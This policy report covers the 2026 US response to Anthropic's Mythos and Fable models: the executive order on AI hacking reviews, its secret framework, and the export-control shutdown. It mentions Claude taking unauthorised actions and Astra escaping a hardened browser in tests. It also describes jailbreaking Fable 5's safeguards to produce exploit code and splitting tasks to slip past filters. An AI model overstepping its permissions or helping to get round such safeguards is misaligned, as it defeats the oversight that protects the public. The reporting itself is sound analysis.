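The Trump administration began its term by cancelling Biden's reporting requirements for frontier models, and in early 2026 was trying to remove Anthropic from government work. Mythos Preview changed the discussion within weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that people in power had ignored earlier warnings about AI hacking but that key people now believed them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

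The government also changed its behaviour. It took an interest in using the model itself, and in May it extended CAISI's testing agreements to more developers. The June executive order then singled out models by their hacking ability rather than mainly by computing power, as Biden's order had. This suggests officials were thinking of the risk Mythos Preview had demonstrated, though they could also see other companies' models improving.

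Anthropic's decision also made it easier for officials to ask for restrictions. A leading developer had said its own model was too dangerous for general release and had shown that it could serve trusted partners instead. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved users, a kind of release Anthropic had already adopted voluntarily.

### Two versions for two groups of users

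On 9 June Anthropic launched two Mythos-class models. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was now confident its new safeguards would stop malicious users from accessing Fable 5's dangerous capabilities. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier, so it had a strong commercial reason to release its best technology.

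Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes Fable 5's main protection as a set of safety classifiers covering hacking, biology research and distillation. If a classifier judged a request high-risk, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The hacking classifier flagged individual requests about planning an attack, writing an exploit or evading defences. Attackers can try to get around such a filter by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps. The launch also came with data-retention requirements, and stored conversations can help a developer detect split tasks.

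On one test of complete simulated attacks, Epoch recorded success rates of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. A user whom the classifiers stopped would therefore get help from Opus 4.8, which succeeded less than half as often as Mythos 5. This fallback let Anthropic sell Mythos 5 for ordinary work without giving every customer its full hacking ability, but only as long as the classifiers worked.

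Researchers objected within hours to a safeguard that secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, because they could not tell when they were getting worse help. Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Later in June, the Commerce Department's export-control order took both models offline. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the government cited a jailbreak risk.

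### The pauses of November 2026

Developers continued to hold models back over the summer. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that was more capable than Mythos 5. It was using the model heavily for programming and generating data but had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra at the time because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability. Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

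On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced two further decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, postponing some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve that model's alignment (how reliably it follows human intentions and values) and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The release pause has no fixed length and applies to models that Anthropic has already trained, although some news reports treated the two decisions as a single six-week pause.

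Anthropic also plans to experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. It had already limited its staff's use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Most progress continues during those six weeks because Anthropic's other research does not stop. The 14-day wait could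 matter more. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

### Why Anthropic paused

Fear of government action could help explain the release pause. After the June order, Anthropic knew that it could lose access to the whole market at short notice if its safeguards had a weakness. Johnson also notes that the party about to take control of the House of Representatives had promised to make AI regulation a priority. But no federal rule governs when a company may start a training run, and Amodei asked in the same essay for a law that could block both releases and training. Lifland quotes him as wanting a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic may therefore have been trying to influence future regulation rather than simply avoid it.

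Liability could also have encouraged the release pause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei accepting that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Anthropic would have struggled to show reasonable care if it had released a model after deciding that its own filters were inadequate. However, a model that does not yet exist cannot harm a customer, and Amodei did not give liability as a reason for the pause.

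Anthropic's own policy best explains the release pause. The company had set the same condition in April, before the government had ordered or requested any limit on a release. The June order probably made Anthropic more cautious about deciding that the condition had been met. But the company was already under government pressure in April, when it was fighting the Pentagon in court and had an interest in appearing both responsible and indispensable.

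Concern about Anthropic's reputation is a more plausible outside influence on the training delay than regulation or liability. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Amodei writes that a reputation for responsible practices helps Anthropic recruit staff. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after his announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

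## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking ability. A defined process for judging frontier models therefore already existed on paper when Amodei called for one in November. The three-page order is public, but the White House has chosen not to publish the framework that agencies wrote to carry it out, so most information about the framework comes from unnamed officials and company staff.

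### From 90 days to 30

The White House planned to issue the order in May but postponed the signing ceremony amid visible disagreement within the administration over how far to go, according to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026). A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, adds that Trump declined to sign the earlier draft because he found it too regulatory. That draft had leaked, and the commentary found the signed order almost identical to it, except that the voluntary review before release had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

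Commentators disagreed about how much Trump had changed the order. Duque thought the final version was narrower than many in Washington had expected. The LessWrong commentary called the shorter review a very small concession. It described the order as a victory for officials concerned about safety over the faction around David Sacks, a Trump adviser who favours faster development.

The shorter period matters more to developers than that commentary implies. A leading company is a few months ahead of its rivals, and a 90-day wait could have used up most of that lead. A 30-day review can overlap with testing that the company would do anyway.

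### Section 3, clause by clause

Under Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to build the review. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, judges each model against it, or both. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn how its model scored.

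Unlike the tests in Biden's 2023 order, these tests measure only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that tends to leave its test environment, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Section 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use protect the developer during that time. The developer can also work with the government to choose which partners get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

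The order counts the 30 days back from the limited release, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Its reference to "other" trusted partners implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model. The order sets no deadline for officials to report their findings and no limit on how long the model stays with selected partners. A company that follows every step could therefore wait well over 30 days before releasing the model to ordinary customers. The order also specifies no consequence for a bad result.

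Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This is the administration's main answer to the charge that it now licenses models, but the clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export controls. It also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought officials were treating the review as a licence could not sue them for breaching section 3(c), though it could challenge an export-control order on other grounds.

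The government also wants to use the models it reviews. Section 2(c) directs CISA to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, gain access to covered models where appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum three days later told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, was reportedly using Mythos Preview by then. An agency that uses the models it reviews benefits from seeing new ones early, whether or not its review makes the public safer.

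The Congressional Research Service expects developers that take part to get closer security cooperation from defence and civilian agencies. In return, they may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and the company's own test results.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

A limited release is useful mainly if defenders repair their software before the model, or a rival's equivalent, becomes widely available. Section 2(d) of the order, which deals with those repairs, gave the Treasury Secretary until 2 July to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to join.

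The clearinghouse coordinates software scanning so that participants do not interfere with one another. It also finds flaws, checks that reported ones are real, decides which repairs are most urgent, and helps distribute patches. Without coordination, several companies with capable models could find the same flaw in an open-source program and send separate reports to the few volunteers who maintain it. Faster repairs would also strengthen a developer's case for moving from limited to general release.

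The Congressional Research Service thinks the clearinghouse could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure if it supplies timely information that operators can act on. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 money for the clearinghouse. Federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and threats also become a valuable target for attackers.

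The NSA's role creates a further difficulty because the clearinghouse exists to get flaws repaired, while an intelligence agency can use unrepaired flaws for spying. The order has no rule for when these aims conflict.

### The August framework

In early July the government was negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and access. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, said an announcement was possible within a week. On 3 August a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*) that the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. An official also confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but did not describe the contents.

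Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August, the White House held staff-level meetings to go through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Her sources described the framework as a current draft, so it may have been less final than the official suggested.

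Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not intend to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The order requires the benchmark to be classified, but not the framework. When Axios raised this, an official replied, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. It draws on several people who were briefed on the meetings or knew about the discussions. The table compares their account with the published order.

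| Question | Text of the order | Framework, as Axios' sources describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | National security risks, without a clear definition |
| Which models? | Any model above the threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, also without a clear definition |
| When do developers share a model? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | As close to public release as possible |
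| Who takes part in the review? | The NSA's director decides on the label after consulting others | Officials from various parts of the administration |
| What protects the model? | Terms on confidentiality, security and use | Limited employee access, high-security storage and detailed access logs |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Organisations that the developer and government select together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

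If the account is right, the framework may cover more risks than the order, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which the order's hacking threshold leaves out. But the framework excludes open models, although nothing in the order does, and it explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang champions open models, took part in the meetings. Huang had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in Washington the week before, but no evidence links those meetings to the exclusion.

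The preference for nearly finished models also changes the purpose of the review. Evaluators see roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards. But they have less time to request fixes, and they learn little about the months when a developer's own staff use the model with weaker safeguards.

Three days after the meetings, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to approach the government, how long a review would take, who would have access to their models or what officials hoped to learn. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the framework.

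The White House had not released the document as of 10 September, according to CBS News. On 13 October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* which models the document covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question particularly affects Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models.

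### Reviews since August

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model that went through the new process. Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it in an early September interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called the review "productive" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The article includes no dates for the review, no test results and no changes that officials requested. It also doesn't specify whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model.

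OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. Organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A full 30-day review before that limited release would have begun on 4 August, the day officials explained the framework to companies. The review was therefore probably shorter, or began under the government's older testing agreements.

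OpenAI had its own reasons for delaying the launch. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model to reach this level, which OpenAI calls "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model broke out of a hardened browser and, in a separate exercise, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

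OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. In the company's tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. Neither this account nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions a federal review.

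The delay thus owed more to OpenAI's policy than to the government's framework. When the company slowed Astra in August, a White House official also described the decision as OpenAI's, telling Axios that it had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The review could have influenced the staged launch, since the model went to the government, then to selected organisations and then to everyone else, the sequence described in the order. But OpenAI has released models in stages since GPT-2, and Astra's hacking ability gave the company a strong reason to do so again.

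Other companies' dealings with the government are less clear. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July, before the framework was complete, that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Anthropic later released one new model in two forms, as it had in June. It offers Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone but limits Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, to people and organisations vetted through its own access programmes.

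It is unclear whether the government reviewed Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. The order does not require developers or officials to disclose that a review took place, what its result was, or whether the model was labeled "covered". The public may learn of a review only if someone involved chooses to mention it, as Altman did.

### Is the review a licence in practice?

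The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one. Its argument rests on four premises.

The argument's best-supported premise is that the government is able and willing to remove a model from the market. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. A court could still find that the department exceeded its powers.

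The think tank also says that other developers saw this and now treat the government's requests as demands. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 is consistent with that view, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate. It sells to the Pentagon and has its own concerns about misuse. Altman told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models improved. His "of course" could mean that he believed in cooperating or that he thought refusing would be unwise.

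The order gives officials less control than the argument assumes over what a licensing authority would decide: the standard a model must meet, who can have it early and when the public can have it. A model that crosses the classified threshold becomes a covered model but is not forbidden, and developers help choose the partners. Astra reached the public even though OpenAI had given it the company's highest risk rating for hacking. Any real control over timing comes from informal requests, such as the one about GPT-5.6, and from the threat of export controls behind them.

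Finally, the think tank objects that the president exercises this power without authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it suggests that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants that power to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

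Critics with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had made the argument when Trump signed the order and considered it proved by the end of June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the June shutdown as the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the launch and without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Before the order, the free-market James Madison Institute had warned that any official choke point for releases would become a political tool. It preferred that developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before launch, which needs no new law.

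The administration's reply cites section 3(c) and the voluntary design of the review, and it describes the law correctly. An analysis in Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute that would support a permit system, and predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one without such a statute. If so, the disclaimer conceded very little, since the president could not have created a licensing requirement by order anyway. Informal pressure is also harder to challenge than a formal permit rule, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest in court.

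"De facto licensing" therefore describes the events of June better than the review that followed. In June the government stopped one company from serving its customers and asked another to hold back a launch. Since August, the only confirmed review has ended with the model on sale, and the longest known delay was initiated by the developer. A fairer test would be whether the Commerce Department used export controls against a developer that declined the review and released a powerful model anyway. If it did, the review would not be voluntary in practice.

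### Secrecy and favouritism

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Tests of hacking ability may include working attacks or unrepaired flaws, and publishing them would help the attackers the review is meant to stop. Secret questions also measure ability more accurately, because a model may have seen published ones during training. OpenAI says that after Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, it worried that the answers had reached the training data, so it built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A published threshold could also tempt a developer to tune a model to score just below it.

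These reasons do not apply to the procedure, because the government could publish how a developer applies, how long a review lasts, which offices take part and how a partner qualifies without revealing any test questions. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision not to publish these details "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. She could not establish whether the White House was protecting national security or avoiding outside criticism.

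Secrecy also creates practical problems inside companies. Most staff at AI developers have no security clearance, as *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out, so the engineers who would have to change a model might not be allowed to know which test it had failed. It also gives an advantage to companies that have seen the framework, because they can plan their tests and launch dates around its rules. A smaller competitor approaching the frontier may not find out that it needs a review until shortly before it hopes to launch. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

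The Center for American Progress is more worried about political favouritism. It argues that, without public criteria, the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. The administration could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president or his family had invested. It could also secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release.

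All three examples are hypothetical. But by the end of August, Judge Lin had found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, and the "woke AI" order had made the political content of models' answers a condition of federal purchases. Transformer wrote in June that, because of the government's quarrel with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials feared the company's models or wanted to hurt the company. Published rules would also help an honest administration, which could cite them when it restricted a model from a company it disliked.

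The reviews reportedly involve officials from many parts of the administration. This could reduce favouritism, because no single office controls the result, but it also makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible for a decision.

### The lawsuit and proposed repairs

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, has sued federal agencies over the secrecy. Hale (2026) reported the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework …*. The group criticises the agencies for revealing very little about how they test frontier models, and alleges that the framework could conceal corruption and the manipulation of AI systems. The allegation is not proof that either has happened. The White House official's comment to Axios could be awkward for the government, because it implied that at least part of what the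 administration is withholding is unclassified. Several senators have also written to the administration to ask about the framework.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. Its proposal would keep the benchmark classified but have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for government sponsors under long-term agreements and already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies concerned.

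The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from AI companies and have no stake in whether a model receives the label. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable.

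This arrangement would protect the review from developers' influence better than from the government's. Several of the proposed centres depend on the Pentagon for much of their work, and the Pentagon is still fighting Anthropic in court. An assessor could catch a technical error in the benchmark, but would find it hard to resist a political decision by its main sponsor.

The federation's other proposal deals with favouritism more directly. NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions an organisation performs. A water utility or a maintainer of widely used software could show that it qualified, while a political party's national committee would struggle to. Publishing these criteria would give attackers no useful information about the tests. But developers still wouldn't know how long a review could last or have a way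 to appeal, which is why the Center for American Progress wants Congress to write the rules instead.

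## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

While agencies were still designing the voluntary review, the government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic shut both down for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The shutdown was not due to the company's own caution, since Anthropic objected to the order and wanted to keep both models available.

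### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic was willing to offer Fable 5 to the public only because of its extra safeguards. Anyone who could remove those safeguards completely would in effect have Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described breaking the safeguards against hacking misuse as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

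Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got past some of them and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Jassy did so that day, but he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

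Accounts of the Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Amodei and his colleagues replied that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

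### Why a ban on foreign nationals cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. Under the deemed-export rule, letting a French engineer use Fable 5 in Chicago counted as an export to France, and letting a foreign employee use it at Anthropic's own offices also counted as an export.

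The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, since a billing address may only show where a customer lives. Anthropic could perhaps have built identity checks, but not in one evening for a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. It therefore also cut off American citizens, whom the order allowed to use the models. Its older models stayed available.

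The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and lawyers dispute whether that law covers a model that customers use over the internet.

### How serious was the bypass?

Officials described a complete failure of Fable 5's protections. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked all the hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

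Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, gives a much milder account. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among those that could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic lists could reproduce the exploit demonstration: those three, GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If a Chinese model could already do this work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have denied China that ability.

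Anthropic's tests show what the Amazon researchers obtained, but they are weaker evidence of what an attacker could have obtained with the same method, because Fable 5's performance on an easy flaw doesn't show how it would have performed on a hard one. The government has published nothing to contradict Anthropic's claim that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but Anthropic chose and ran the comparisons itself.

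Anthropic also played down the exploit. Its 12 June statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not any exploit code. Its fuller account described the bypass as minor and said it unlocked routine defensive work. Yet guidelines that Anthropic published in early July list exploit development among the high-risk tasks that Fable 5 should block. By that standard, the safeguards failed to block a task they were meant to block, even though cheaper models would also have produced the exploit.

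Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The government also had warning before the Amazon finding that Fable 5's safeguards could be partly bypassed. In tests before launch, Britain's AISI got single answers about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours, and extended its method to multi-step tasks in about two days, SC Media reported. AISI did not get the model to complete a long attack, and it cautioned that its brief tests did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with those of other models. Anthropic published these results in its launch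 documents on 9 June. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon finding was less serious than what AISI had already done.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for intervention. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If attackers could easily remove those safeguards, the public version would carry much the same risk, and governments routinely act against risks of that size in other technologies. This argument depends on how much the bypass unlocked, which the two sides dispute.

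### The government's reasons

The export-control order makes more sense as a response to fears about foreign access than as a remedy for a jailbreak. A ban on foreign users would not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak, and the order also covered Mythos 5, whose trusted partners already had access with fewer safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters.

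Officials had been worrying about this for weeks. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos Preview before Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended the company's access when the government asked. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

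*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the Mythos model. The evidence is not public, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the suspicion with the company, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

Another official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This reason had little to do with Anthropic's safeguards. On that view, the shutdown was meant to give defenders time, much as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview had done in April.

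Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. Trump adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after he refused. Other officials accused the company of "recklessness" and said its staff had told them Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat, executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and the company had never refused to fix anything. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order on AI testing.

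That last complaint is weak. The order was voluntary and ten days old, and the agencies had until August to design the review. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and people close to the company say officials explicitly approved it. No official has publicly explained what more Anthropic should have done under the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter did not need their formal approval.

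His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have changed its mind during June, or Anthropic may have reported only the favourable part of its judgment. Or officials may have acted on the reports from Amazon and others without a technical assessment of the bypass. Publishing CAISI's assessment could settle the matter, but the Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop making its evaluations public.

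BIS could act within a day of Jassy's call because the order didn't need a review by other departments. But that also meant no other agency had to check whether the bypass was as serious as officials believed, or whether a ban on foreign nationals would cut off Americans too.

### From partial access to full release

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick later that month while Amodei stayed in the background, and that people close to the talks thought this had reduced friction.

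On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change (Fortune, 2026).

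Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This fits the concern about foreign access, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The annex also gave officials a direct say in who Anthropic's customers would be, which the company had presented in April as its own choice.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He wrote that a licence was no longer necessary given BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. He added that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" seems inconsistent with Trump's order four weeks earlier, which disclaimed licensing.

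*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions attached to the order's withdrawal: Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. After the order ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could regain access to Mythos 5.

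### The new classifier and its costs

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may provide some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would block others.

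Blocked requests still go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as they did at launch, but the new classifier blocks more of them. Anthropic warned that these would include some routine coding and debugging requests, but did not say how many more harmless requests would be affected.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop clearly criminal work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do. To catch more of these requests, Anthropic had already set the classifiers to block a large share of low-risk ones too, such as looking for flaws that other widely available models can find. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and places the Amazon bypass inside it. Fixing the bypass therefore meant blocking more of the work that the company considers mostly harmless.

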